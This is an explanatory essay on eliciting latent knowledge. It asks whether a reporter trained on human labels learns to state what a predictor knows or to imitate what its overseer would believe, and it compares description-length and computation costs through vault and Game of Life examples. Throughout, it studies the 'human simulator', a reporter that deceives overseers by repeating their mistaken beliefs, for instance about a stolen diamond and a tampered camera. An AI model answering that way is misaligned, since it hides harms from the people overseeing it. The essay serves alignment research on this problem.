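# Is it cheaper for an AI to report what it knows or to predict what its overseer believes?

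## What are the two ways of answering, and how is their cost measured?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a machine-learning model to report what it has inferred about the world when its trainers cannot check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep powerful AI systems acting as people intend.

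People who train a model to answer questions usually collect questions they can answer themselves, then adjust the model until its answers match theirs. The model can do this by translating its own knowledge into human terms or by predicting what those people would say. Both methods give correct answers as long as the people are right. When something fools them, translation still gives the true answer, but prediction repeats their mistake. If honest translation needs a shorter program or less computation than prediction, then training that penalizes length or computation might select it.

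### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that uses many sensors and actuators to protect a diamond. The AI system that operates it is built around a *predictor*, a model that takes in a camera's video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted video that model scores highest.

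Many of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and some might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. In a popular account, *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The predicted video looks perfect, but the diamond is gone. The predictor could foresee that video only because its calculations took the tampering into account. It "knows" about the theft in the sense that some feature of its computation tracks the theft and makes its predictions accurate. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge, and rely on cases where nobody would dispute the word.

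The proposed remedy is to attach a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter's training labels are the judgements of a person, the *overseer*.

### What each kind of reporter computes

Christiano and colleagues make the alternatives precise by assuming that the predictor and the overseer each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a graph whose nodes stand for variables and whose arrows show which variables depend on which. Inference means fixing some nodes at their observed values and computing probabilities for the rest.

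A small example with invented numbers shows the difference. The predictor's net has a node for what occupies each point in the room, nodes for the memory cells in the camera's software, and a node for the image. For one sequence of actions, inference in this net gives a 99% probability that the pedestal is empty and the software is replaying an old frame, so the predicted image shows a diamond. The overseer's net has only four nodes: the actions, the location of the diamond, whether anyone has tampered with the camera, and the image. The overseer doesn't understand the actions, and assigns a 10% probability to the thief succeeding and, independently, a 1% probability to tampering.

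A *direct translator* has a function for each of the overseer's concepts that maps the predictor's nodes to that concept. For "location of the diamond", the function looks up the points that make up the pedestal and checks whether they contain a diamond. They almost certainly do not, so the reporter answers "No".

A *human simulator* runs the overseer's inference on only the video, the actions and the predicted image from the predictor. In the overseer's net, a clean picture of a diamond can arise because the diamond is there (probability 0.9), or because the thief succeeded and the camera shows a false image (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). The chance that the diamond is gone is therefore 0.001 / 0.901, about 0.1%, so the reporter confidently answers "Yes". The human simulator fills in the overseer's net with what the overseer would believe on seeing the evidence, rather than with what the overseer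 should believe, as the direct translator does.

### Why the labels cannot settle it

The obvious training plan uses only easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault, so the overseer can follow everything that happens and any tampering is clumsy enough to spot. The table compares three such cases with a hard one.

| What happens | Overseer's belief | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
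| The thief fails | Diamond is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| The thief walks out in full view | Diamond is gone | "No" | "No" |
| The thief tapes a crooked photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | Diamond is gone | "No" | "No" |
| Corrupted software replays an old frame while the thief takes the diamond | Diamond is there | "No" | "Yes" |

Only the easy cases can be labeled reliably, and both reporters give the same answers on those. They therefore have the same loss, which measures error, and adding more easy cases would not change this. Training uses gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce the loss, so something other than the labels must determine which reporter it produces.

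Mistaken labels do more damage. Suppose the hard case enters the training set with the overseer's sincere but mistaken answer, "Yes". The human simulator matches the label, and the direct translator is penalized for answering correctly. Making the translator shorter or faster doesn't reduce that penalty, because the answer loss depends only on outputs. The error must be systematic, meaning that someone with a good model of the overseer could have predicted it. A random labeling error penalizes both reporters equally.

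Christiano and colleagues consider label errors the more tractable problem, though they note that some writers treat them as the main obstacle. Training could penalize an answer only when the overseer judges it unambiguously worse than an alternative. A second AI could point out ways the overseer might be wrong, so that doubtful cases are excluded. Developers could also look for the few examples with an outsized influence on the reporter and relabel them more carefully. They think an error rate of one in a billion is potentially achievable with such measures. This judgement is theoretical, and even if it is correct, the tie between the reporters remains.

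### Three costs

If the reporters fit the labels equally well, some other property has to decide between them. Three such properties recur in the literature, and people often conflate them as "simplicity".

*Description length* is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes a given thing, in some fixed programming language. A reporter's description length includes only the bits it adds to the predictor. *Computation per answer* is the number of elementary steps the reporter takes to answer one question, excluding those the predictor has already done. A program can be low on one measure and very high on the other. For example, a program that opens a lock by trying every combination takes only a few lines to write but may run for centuries, while a table of answers to every possible question gives each answer immediately but needs a huge number of bits.

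No general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program, so practitioners use *parameter count* or *weight norm*, the sum of the squares of a network's parameters, as a loose substitute. Christiano and colleagues' sample code uses the squared norm as the complexity penalty and elapsed time as the speed penalty. Every network with the same architecture has the same number of parameters, whatever it computes. In many common networks, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next changes the norm but none of the outputs. An ordinary network also performs the same number of multiplications on every input, so a speed penalty has an effect only where the parameters control how long the reporter runs.

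### Combining length and time

Computer scientists had ways of putting length and time on one scale long before anyone applied them to this problem. Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a paper that first appeared in 1984, discusses the measure now known as Levin complexity. For a string x,

Kt(x) = min over p of { |p| + log₂ t(p, x) }

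where p ranges over the programs that output x, |p| is the length of p in bits, and t(p, x) is the time p takes. (Levin writes it with natural logarithms.)

The logarithm comes from a method of searching through all programs at once. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, explains that the search gives each program p a fraction 2^(−|p|) of the available time. A program that needs t steps on its own therefore finishes after roughly t × 2^|p| steps of the search, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is |p| + log₂ t. One extra bit of program adds as much to this score as doubling the running time. A 100-bit program that runs for 2^40 steps scores 140, and a 130-bit program that does the same job in 2^5 steps scores 135. The longer program ranks better because its score is lower, although it would rank worse on length alone.

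Levin complexity scores the single best program. A *prior* instead spreads probability over all possible outputs before any data come in. The classic example, the Solomonoff prior, gives every program that outputs x a weight of 2^(−|p|) and ignores time altogether. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, proposed an alternative. Its starting point, which Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, restates, is that all the strings no method can compute within time t should together receive a probability at most inversely proportional to t. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved that up to a constant factor the resulting prior is

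S(x) = Σ over p of 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x)

where the sum again runs over the programs that output x. Doubling the running time halves a program's weight, and one extra bit cuts it to a quarter. Filan and colleagues also studied a variant with 2^(−|p|) in the numerator, which brings back Levin's rate of exchange, one bit for one doubling.

These formulas need some care when applied to reporters, because they measure the production of one string, whereas a reporter answers many questions. Its description is counted once, but the computation recurs with every answer. The logarithm also gives time very little weight. A thousandfold slowdown adds only about ten bits to Kt, while the speed penalty of Christiano and colleagues counts elapsed time in full. Suppose that the direct translator needs a thousand more bits than the human simulator but runs a thousand times faster. It then scores much worse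 under Levin's measure and better under a pure speed penalty. We therefore learn little from a claim that honesty is "simpler" until we know which measure the speaker means.

### How a penalty breaks the tie

A *regularizer* is a penalty that developers add to the training loss in order to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. With θ for the reporter's parameters, the regularized loss is

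L(θ) = L_answer(θ) + λ · R(θ)

where L_answer measures the mismatch with the overseer's labels, R is the chosen cost, and λ is a positive number that sets how much the cost matters. The sample code of Christiano and colleagues sets λ to 0.1.

D denotes the direct translator and H the human simulator. With error-free labels their answer losses are equal, so H's total loss minus D's is λ · (R(H) − R(D)). The sign of this difference does not depend on λ, so even a very small penalty favours the reporter with the lower R, provided that training finds the minimum of the loss. Whether real training does so is an empirical question.

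Label errors change the sum. Suppose that a wrong answer costs one unit of loss, and that a fraction ε of the labels is wrong in ways that the simulator copies and the translator does not. The translator then has the lower total only if

ε < λ · (R(H) − R(D))

If translation costs more, the right-hand side is negative and even perfect labels will not help. If translation costs less, the right-hand side is a positive margin, and some label errors within it do no harm. This is why Christiano and colleagues consider cost before data quality. Raising λ widens the margin, but if λ is too high, the penalty outweighs the labels, and the reporter with the lowest total is one that costs almost nothing and says "Yes" to everything.

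### Arguing from the worst case

Christiano and colleagues test each proposed penalty with a game between two roles, usually played by the same researchers. A *builder* proposes a training strategy. A *breaker* describes a test case, which is a way the predictor and the overseer might reason. The builder says which reporter training should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that would do at least as well in training. The builder may then object that the test case is inconsistent or that the strategy would produce the good reporter anyway. If the objection fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

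In one early round, the builder suggests that a person operate the vault, deliberately try to fool other people, and then label the result, since the operator knows what really happened. This defeats a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer. The breaker replies with a reporter that makes the best inferences it can with human concepts, and so catches every trick a human operator could devise. It still misses an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

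The breaker's scenario has to be coherent, but it doesn't have to be likely. Real predictors are surely messier than a Bayes net, as Christiano and colleagues admit, but they argue that a method fit for messy systems should also work on a tidy one. The reporter's failure must also be beyond dispute, which means that the model must understand the question, its answer must be plainly false, and its own predictions must depend on the truth. Such a counterexample refutes the claim that a strategy works for every possible predictor. It doesn't show how often the strategy would fail in practice, and a penalty with a known counterexample may still work on most of the models that people train.

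The researchers set such a strict standard because a method that works on systems of roughly human ability might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find another. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* says that many of the resulting objections will strike readers as speculative, nitpicky or bizarre, and that the researchers admit this. The researchers did not take the repeated counterexamples as proof that the problem is hopeless, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

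## Which way takes fewer bits to specify?

Christiano has given reasons for both answers. In 2021 he argued that predicting the overseer takes a shorter program. That December, he and his colleagues began their discussion of penalties with an intuition that favours translation. The arguments are compatible because they assume different things about how much of the work the predictor has already done.

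### A pointer to the labels

A system that predicts video of ordinary human life has to predict what people say, decide and write down, so it needs a good model of people. If the labelers of the training data live in the world it predicts, that model covers them too. Christiano's example is a system trained to answer questions about the near future, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. Suppose it predicts that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow and that no labeler will find out.

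To report the blackmail, the direct translator must identify which patterns among the predictor's variables count as Alice, as a threat and as a payment, and how these relate to the words in the question. It therefore has to encode the meaning of natural language, which Christiano expects to contain a lot of incompressible information. The human simulator only needs a pointer to the answer a labeler would enter in the training set. The predictor has already computed that answer, and it is already in English.

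He illustrated the difference with round numbers. The world model takes N bits, where N is a trillion, and both reporters need it. The pointer takes 1,000 bits and the translation 10,000, so the totals are

human simulator: N + 1,000 bits

direct translator: N + 10,000 bits

The 9,000-bit gap is less than a hundred-millionth of either total. It is still decisive under a prior that weights each program by 2^(−length), because the shared N bits cancel and leave the simulator 2^9000 times as probable as the translator. In the regularized loss, with description length as the penalty, R(H) − R(D) is −9,000, so no positive λ favors the translator. Christiano did not estimate these numbers from any real model, but the result is the same for any pointer shorter than the translation.

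The translator's extra bits are partly redundant because they specify what words mean, which could already be worked out from the predictor's information about how people use them. Christiano later proposed a training scheme with two answering parts, intended to recover the duplicated bits.

### When the reporter must build its own overseer

Christiano and colleagues first consider a reporter that gets no such help. The human simulator has to contain the overseer's whole Bayes net, with every concept and every relation between concepts, as well as an inference procedure and a way to extract the video from the predictor's state. The translator needs only its lookup function for each concept. It doesn't have to encode how often thieves succeed or cameras fail, because the predictor's calculations already include those rates.

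Some invented numbers show what this intuition depends on. Suppose the overseer has 1,000 concepts, and describing how each one connects to the others takes 100 bits. (Naming one concept out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so 100 bits can specify five connections, with another 10 bits for the strength of each.) If inference and extracting the video take 5,000 bits, the simulator takes 105,000 bits in total. The translator takes 50,000 bits if defining a concept in the predictor's terms takes 50 bits, and 150,000 if it takes 150. The two are equal at 105 bits per definition. Translation is therefore simpler if finding a concept in the predictor takes fewer bits than describing how that concept relates to the overseer's other beliefs.

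Christiano made the comparison more exact in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021). He treats the overseer's world model as a set S of possible histories, a prior P that gives each history s a probability, and a function O that gives the video each history would produce. The predictor has its own versions, S′, P′ and O′. A function called Answer takes a question q and a probability distribution over the overseer's histories, and returns an answer in words. Given a video ω, the human simulator and the direct translator compute, respectively,

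HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The human simulator discards every history that would not have produced the video and weighs the rest by the overseer's prior. For the direct translator, the predictor does the same with its own histories, and a correspondence c converts the result into the overseer's terms. The correspondence might group small parts into whole objects, or sort plants into trees and other familiar categories. Both formulas use Answer, so the bits needed to specify it don't affect the comparison. The translator still needs bits to specify c, and the simulator needs bits to specify P and O.

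The 105,000 bits above assume that the simulator must specify the overseer's model from scratch, and Christiano suspects that it can use fewer. The overseer and the predictor describe the same world, so in ordinary situations they should roughly agree on which videos are likely. A learner that already has the predictor can rule out every candidate for the overseer's model that disagrees with it, and needs bits only to choose among the rest. If people acquire their world models by looking for simple ones that predict well, the right candidate will be among the simplest that remain, and few bits will identify it. Christiano sees no comparable reason to expect that c can be specified in few bits.

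He calls this argument shaky. He does not know how to define the rough agreement between the models, and he acknowledges that c might save as many bits as it takes to specify, since c and the predictor together mostly determine the overseer's model. He also doubts that human thought has this form, and recommends working through specific examples to confirm that the problem is real.

### What changes when the parts share machinery

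The pointer argument relies on *weight sharing*, in which two parts of a network use the same parameters. A description of the whole network includes those parameters only once, so a reporter can reuse the predictor's model of people while adding almost no bits to the description.

| What the reporter can reuse | Human simulator adds | Direct translator adds |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor's model of people | A pointer to the labeler's answer | Definitions of the overseer's concepts, and the meaning of the questions |
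| No model of people | The overseer's concepts and their relations, an inference procedure, and the meaning of the questions | Definitions of the overseer's concepts, and the meaning of the questions |

If the reporter can reuse the predictor's model of the overseer, the simulator takes far fewer bits to specify, while the translator takes as many as before. This requires the predictor to have a usable model of the overseer, and a system that only forecasts images of an empty vault may not have one. Christiano and colleagues think a realistic predictor will, and that reuse is almost inevitable if developers train the predictor and the reporter jointly.

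Stopping the reporter from reusing that model would not be enough. In the invented example, it removes the short pointer, but the reporter can still build its own model of the overseer in 105,000 bits. If translation takes 150,000, simulation is still simpler. Christiano had the shared case in mind when he first wrote about the problem, but he and his colleagues later set it aside for this reason and focused on a simulator that the reporter builds itself. They describe the change as a small step forward. A remedy for that case has to exploit something other than simplicity. The two kinds of simulator behave similarly in other respects, so the same remedy should also work against the one that reuses the predictor's model. The self-built simulator is also the more general counterexample, since it applies even to predictors in domains that have nothing to do with people.

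In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), Christiano came to a similar view when he considered hiding all facts about people from the model, so that a reporter would have no knowledge of people to reuse. In practice, the objects people make reveal something about how they reason and which concepts they find natural. A reporter that predicts people could use those clues when an honest one might not be able to. Even if the concealment were perfect, a reporter could still build its own simulator, because the training questions and their answers contain enough information to infer the overseer's world model.

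Weight sharing also creates a dilemma over label errors. If a reporter can learn from 10,000 examples, it can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000, so developers have a reason to minimise the number of labels it needs. Sharing parameters with the predictor would be a natural way to do that, but Christiano and colleagues advise against it because the shared parameters might bias the reporter towards imitation.

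Christiano and colleagues doubt that the translator gains an advantage when the predictor models people. The argument for an advantage is that a description of how the overseer's concepts match the predictor's variables also carries information about the predictor, so some of the translator's bits might also shorten the description of the predictor itself. This could save more bits when the predictor is complicated, and one that models human psychology cannot be very simple. But the human simulator also specifies how people answer questions, so it saves just as many bits on the part of the predictor that models people. The translator would have to make up the difference in length on the rest of the predictor, as it would if the predictor contained no people.

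### One question at a time

Christiano and colleagues also consider training a separate reporter for each category of question, or even for one fixed question, such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal. The translator then needs only a few definitions, but the human simulator still needs the overseer's model of the world, because the overseer's answer depends on beliefs about thieves, cameras and much else.

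In the example with 150-bit definitions, a translator for one concept takes 150 bits to specify, while the simulator takes 105,000. Translation takes fewer bits than simulation if the reporter covers fewer than 700 concepts. With six or fewer, it also takes fewer bits than a 1,000-bit pointer.

These figures somewhat favor the translator, because a simulator built for one question can leave out most of the overseer's beliefs. The four-node net in the vault example was enough to produce the overseer's mistaken answer about the diamond. At the same rates, a net of that size would take 5,400 bits, including the inference procedure. Developers would also have to keep the narrow reporters separate, because a thousand of them with shared parameters could all use one model of the overseer, which would then take only 105 bits per concept again.

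Christiano and colleagues reject narrow reporters as a complete solution for a different reason. A single definition can be arbitrarily long, and as the predictor grows, even "diamond" may need a longer description than the overseer's entire model. They think a narrow reporter that people could trust would still be useful, because developers could train a general reporter and require it to agree with the narrow one on every question both can answer.

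### Honesty as the natural thing to learn

Christiano reports that many of the optimists in his seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers expected to find a way to get capable models to report their beliefs honestly, even on questions people cannot check. The predictor has to understand a situation to predict it, and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer a question about it. He and his colleagues find this plausible at first sight.

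Optimists expect that a translator that reports what the AI knows can be specified in few bits. If a single neuron in the predictor tracks whether the diamond is in the room, specifying the translator takes little more than that neuron's address, which is about 20 bits in a network of a million neurons. Christiano and colleagues agree that this case would be fairly straightforward, and that a penalty on complexity could help find the neuron.

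However, a predictor with such familiar concepts might also have a neuron that tracks whether a person *thinks* the diamond is in the room. Its address also takes 20 bits, so a length penalty would not favor the neuron that tracks the diamond itself. Christiano and colleagues suggest that researchers might tell the two neurons apart by their connections to other neurons, which neither address describes. A length penalty therefore clearly favors translation only where the reporter has no equally short way to find the overseer's beliefs.

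Definitions may not be short in real systems. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2021 that large language models contained some computations people could recognize and many they could not. They thought these models might mostly use human concepts, but also that some of the models' thinking might have no short explanation in human terms. They did not think anyone knew enough to be confident in the first, more optimistic possibility.

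## Does the simplicity ranking reverse as the world model grows?

A translator has to define each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables, so its length depends on the predictor. The length of a self-built human simulator depends almost entirely on the overseer. Christiano and colleagues base their main counterexample to complexity penalties on this difference. They keep the overseer's Bayes net the same and make the predictor's larger and larger. The simulator needs the same concepts, relations and inference procedure, so its description stays about the same length. The translator may need longer and longer definitions, with no obvious upper bound. Eventually the translator becomes the longer program, and the penalty favors the simulator instead.

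In their example, a reporter has to say how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the room as a set of rigid bodies, the translator needs a function that recognizes which bodies are people. If the predictor represents molecules, the translator must also group molecules into bodies. Representing atoms would add another step, and representing fields would add one more. The simulator doesn't get longer, because the overseer's idea of a person in a room is the same in every case.

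The ranking can reverse only if translation starts out as the shorter program. If the reporter can reuse the predictor's model of people, a pointer to the labeler's answer may already be shorter than translation, and the gap would only widen as the predictor grows.

### Different concepts for the same world

The counterexample requires the predictor's concepts to move further from the overseer's as the predictor grows. Size alone does not lengthen the translation between them. A predictor that gains a million variables about the weather on another continent can keep the variables that track the diamond, so the definition of "diamond" stays the same. Researchers call a difference between the two sets of concepts an *ontology mismatch*, and the search for the right correspondence *ontology identification*.

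The layers of physics are the standard example of such a mismatch, but Christiano and colleagues don't think one is very likely, and they think it would be comparatively easy to handle. Scientists could work out how the new structures give rise to the old ones, and a suitable regularizer could probably identify the translation.

A predictor might also use concepts broader than ours. It might forecast events decades ahead from principles about how ideas spread through societies, without any variable for what a particular person wants or believes. A translation into statements about individuals should still exist, since the same predictor should be good at forecasting what individuals say, but the translation could be very indirect.

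Christiano and colleagues worry most about mismatches that can't be described that neatly. A predictor's rules of thumb might be inseparable from its information about particular things, or it might rely on a web of correlations that captures real regularities without any hierarchy of parts and wholes. In such cases it is hard to say what a translation would look like, and harder still to count its bits. They say they have no precise account of what the translating functions should do, or even why such functions should exist. Intuitively, they think both models predict well because each corresponds to reality in some way, so a translation should go from the predictor's variables to reality and then to the overseer's concepts.

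### A world made of cells

To get around this difficulty, they used a toy world in which the correct translation is obvious, John Conway's Game of Life. The game is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes alive, and all other cells die or stay dead.

The overseer in this world cannot see single cells. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier write-up that came out of a week of work with Christiano, describes the overseer's camera as producing a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 squares every 10^8 steps. Each square shows only the number of live cells in a region of 10^7 by 10^7, so one number summarizes 10^14 cells.

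The overseer explains these counts with a short list of objects. In the version by Christiano and colleagues, object D has a count of five and moves diagonally, and object E has a count of 13 and moves in a straight line along the grid. Two catch-all categories cover regions that change unpredictably ("active") and regions that stay still ("stable"). The overseer believes, for example, that an active region emits a D on 2% of steps. Players of the game call D a glider and know which five cells form it, but the overseer doesn't.

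The predictor works with the cells themselves. It keeps the possible histories of the whole grid that fit the observed counts. Suppose three histories remain, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and someone asks how likely a D is to be at a certain location at step 30. The direct translator looks up the cell pattern for D and checks each history for it. If the pattern appears in the two more probable histories, the answer is 80%. The human simulator instead works out what counts each history would produce, infers objects from those counts as the overseer would, and reports the overseer's probability.

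The human simulator and the translator give different answers when the counts are misleading. In *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, people protect a glider with thick walls of still cells. An adversary turns part of a wall into a churning region with a constant cell count. The overseer sees the usual counts and believes the wall is intact, so the human simulator reports an intact wall. The translator reports the churning region, because the predictor tracks changing cells.

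*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* also argues that simulation adds very few bits. Its training answers come from people who know how things turned out. The overseer's model is too crude to produce those answers, so the system has to learn the real rules. It also has to learn the overseer's model to understand the questions. Once it has both, simulation needs only some simple instructions for using them, whereas translation also needs the correspondence between them. On these assumptions, the simulator is shorter than the translator however large the world model is, so the ranking does not reverse.

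Christiano and colleagues start from assumptions more favorable to translation. Their translator needs a table that gives the cell pattern for each object, and their simulator needs the overseer's beliefs about how objects behave. They assume the rest of each program is short, so they compare the lengths of the table and the beliefs.

Suppose the overseer's objects consist of more and more cells. The table has to specify every cell, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. Christiano and colleagues say the description of how objects behave grows more slowly. They don't derive this, but their list of objects makes it plausible. If E had 13 million cells instead of 13, the cell count in the overseer's entry for it would take about 24 bits instead of 4, while a cell-by-cell description would become about a million times longer. Larger objects might also behave in more complicated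 ways, in which case the overseer would need additional rules and the gap would be smaller.

The claim about the table also needs qualifying, because a pattern can have a much shorter description than a list of its cells. A repetitive pattern can be described by one tile and an instruction to repeat it. Even an irregular pattern might be "the smallest one that travels at this speed", which a short program could find by trying every pattern in turn. The search could take an extremely long time, but a penalty on description length alone ignores that. Such shortcuts are rare among all patterns on a given patch of grid, since a counting argument shows that fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. But patterns that hold together as they move are also rare, so the argument doesn't establish how many of them have short descriptions. Christiano and colleagues claim only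 that the table *could* become longer than the beliefs, which is enough for a counterexample.

### Where the costs cross

An illustrative calculation shows how the ranking changes. Let n be the number of cells in a typical pattern, and suppose that the translator takes n bits while the simulator takes 200 + 10√n. These formulas are invented and have the growth rates that the Game of Life argument requires. The costs are equal when

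n = 200 + 10√n

which gives √n = 20, and therefore n = 400.

| Cells in a pattern (n) | Translator, in bits | Simulator, in bits | Shorter program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 300 | Translator |
| 400 | 400 | 400 | Neither |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,200 | Simulator |

Under a prior that halves a program's weight for each extra bit, the translator is 2^200 times as probable as the simulator at n = 100, but at n = 10,000 the simulator is 2^8800 times as probable.

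The crossing point is very sensitive to the constants. If each cell in a pattern took a tenth of a bit instead of one bit, perhaps because the patterns were fairly regular, the two lengths would be equal at about n = 13,700, roughly 34 times the original crossing point. If translation grew as 5√n, the translator would remain shorter at every size. A crossing exists when translation grows faster than simulation, but the growth rates alone don't establish whether any actual predictor is near it.

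Christiano and colleagues suggest that the disorder of real networks could delay the problem. As a caricature, they imagine a method that works on a tidy Bayes net with up to 10^9 parameters. The same method might work on a realistic network with up to 10^12, because most of those parameters would not specify a single unified model of the world. A developer who tested the penalty on predictors too small for the ranking to reverse would get honest reporters, and could not tell from the easy training cases when a larger predictor had passed the point of reversal.

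### Can anything bound the translation?

If a correct translation can be arbitrarily complex, a training process that considers only programs up to some fixed complexity may never find it. The alignment researcher Abram Demski therefore looks for a bound on this complexity. He is mainly concerned with computation, but his proposed definition also includes description length. He distinguishes three levels of difficulty, based on what it means for a predictor to know something.

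At level 3, the hardest level, the predictor counts as knowing whatever anyone could infer from a full record of its computation. This standard is far too demanding for a reporter. If the record shows how a set of dominoes is arranged, the reporter has to work out how they will fall, even if the predictor never did.

Level 2 includes only information that someone could extract at a reasonable cost. A person with a book that describes a fast sorting algorithm can use the algorithm, but a person with an encrypted copy of the book cannot. Demski makes this more exact with what he calls L-knowledge. Consider a program that reads the record of the predictor's computation and reports whether it can determine some fact, and if so, what the fact is. If the program has length K and runs for time T, the predictor has L-knowledge of the fact when

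K + log T < L

and the program reports that it can determine the fact in the case at hand. The left-hand side has the same form as Levin complexity.

The program has to be right in every situation where it claims to know the answer. Otherwise a program that always printed "yes" would count as knowledge whenever "yes" happened to be true. A program could still get around this by claiming knowledge in only one situation and having that answer written into it. Demski doesn't mind counting too much as knowledge, since a reporter that reveals more than the predictor knows is still safe. He is more concerned that the definition might leave something out. A program that is right 95% of the time doesn't count as knowledge, although a predictor could plan a theft using information that reliable. He conjectures that any fact the predictor uses to make plans will be L-knowledge for a fairly low L.

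Level 1 requires the predictor to know what it knows. A person might believe that water consists of tiny demons and still predict everything about it that a chemist would. In one sense this person has the chemist's knowledge but isn't aware of it. Deception seems to require such awareness, because a deceiver has to know that a truthful answer is available. Restricting the problem to this level might limit the computation needed to find a translation as well as to run it. Demski has no formal definition of level 1.

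Christiano questions whether unbounded translation makes the problem intractable. A translation may grow without limit as the predictor grows, but he doesn't expect it to grow without limit relative to the predictor. If knowledge means information the predictor uses to reduce its loss, then the reporter might need no more complexity than the part of the predictor that uses that information, plus a term that depends on the overseer's model. For example, the translator might always be 0.1% as complex as the predictor. Training both together would then be only slightly harder than training the predictor alone.

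Even if Christiano's bound holds, the ranking can still reverse. For a predictor of a trillion bits, 0.1% is a billion bits, while the self-built simulator in the earlier example took 105,000. A length penalty compares the reporters only with each other, so it would still favor the simulator. The bound would keep the honest reporter small enough to be practical, but developers would still need some other way to select it.

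The bound is also less convincing for description length than for computation. The rules of the Game of Life fit in a few lines, but a table of large, irregular patterns could be far longer. Christiano and colleagues say that the worst cases are those in which identifying human concepts takes more complexity than the original predictor, because a reporter can then make up the structure people are looking for. A realistic predictor also has to specify which starting arrangements of matter are likely, including those that form people. That would lengthen the predictor and might make such cases rarer.

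Tying knowledge to the predictor's loss creates another difficulty. Suppose the predictor predicts that a thief will put a screen in front of the camera. Once the screen is up, nothing behind it affects the predicted video, so by this definition the predictor might not "know" whether the diamond is there. A predictor might also represent the diamond's position and the vault's boundaries without ever calculating whether the diamond is inside the vault. We would want the reporter to do that calculation, but there is no limit to how many further questions people could ask or how much calculation each might need.

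The length of a reporter is easier to bound for one question at a time. People can break "Is the diamond in the vault?" into questions about where the diamond is, where the walls are, and how to compare the two. If the lookups take 50 bits each and the comparison takes 30, a reporter needs at most 130 bits to answer the question. A reporter for any finite list of such questions then has a bounded length too. But this reasoning assumes that each lookup takes few bits, and an ontology mismatch is a reason to doubt that. If finding the diamond among the predictor's variables takes a million bits, the bound is over a million bits, and the simulator may still be shorter.

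### What might prevent the reversal

Christiano and colleagues concede that their example of ever deeper physics cannot continue forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. But a finite world can still be vastly more complicated than any person's model of it, so this limit helps only if it comes early enough. In the illustrative calculation, a world whose patterns never exceeded 300 cells would always favor the translator, but one whose patterns stopped at 10,000 cells would not.

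The overseer may change too. If people use AI assistants that improve along with the predictor, a simulator has to reproduce what these better-informed people would believe, so its description should also get longer. Christiano accepts this in principle but is unsure that it can continue indefinitely. There may be a limit to how complex an account of the world people can reach by doing science. Assistants that share parameters with the predictor might also add little that the predictor doesn't already contain.

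The ranking would also not reverse if capable predictors ended up with roughly the same concepts as people. This seems most likely for language models, because they learn from text that uses human concepts. Definitions might then stay short however large the models became.

One reason to expect this to stop being true at some point is that human concepts are useful to creatures with limited computation, but they aren't the most accurate way to predict everything. With unlimited computation, a predictor would do better to simulate individual air molecules than to reason about wind. A model's concepts could therefore become more like ours as it improves, then less like ours as it improves further. Seeing the first trend in weaker models would not show whether it reverses before or after the models whose answers people most need to trust. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues thought language models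 might become harder to understand as they reached and passed human abilities.

A language model's fluency in human terms is weak evidence on this point. It has to produce human words to predict human text, whatever concepts it uses internally, so the words could be a report of what it has inferred or a prediction of what a person would write. Similar internal representations in different models would not be enough either, since the models could share concepts that no person has. A more direct test would be to measure, across increasingly capable models, how long a description is needed to read the same human concept from each at the same accuracy. Some test cases would have to be ones where people are mistaken, because otherwise the description might pick out what people believe instead of what is true.

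## Which way takes less computation per question?

A short program can take a very long time to run, so comparing reporters' lengths in bits does not show which one answers faster. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing or capping the computation a reporter uses. Their intuition is that a direct translator looks up something the predictor has already computed, while a human simulator must work through the overseer's whole model of the world to answer even one question.

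The difference comes from how a Bayes net handles evidence. A program can easily generate an imaginary case from the net by starting with the variables that depend on nothing else and picking each value in turn. Explaining a given video is harder, because the program has to find the combinations of hidden variables that could have produced it. The simplest method lists every combination and computes its probability. If the overseer is unsure about 20 yes-or-no matters, such as whether the guard is awake, there are 2^20, or about a million, combinations. The translator only checks the points that make up the pedestal. If there are 1,000 of them, it needs about 1,000 steps, a thousandth of the simulator's work, not counting the inference the predictor did to fill in those points.

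### When looking things up is slow

Lookup may take a lot of computation when the predictor is very large. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with 10^13 nodes. Almost any question might depend on a great many of them, so the total computation could be large even if the reporter did something trivial with each. Suppose the translator has to visit 1% of the nodes, which takes 10^11 steps per question. The simulator still needs a million steps because the overseer's model has not changed, so it is 100,000 times faster than the translator.

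The Game of Life makes this argument more exact. To confirm that an object's pattern appears in a possible history of the grid, the translator must check every cell in the pattern, so the number of checks equals the number of cells.

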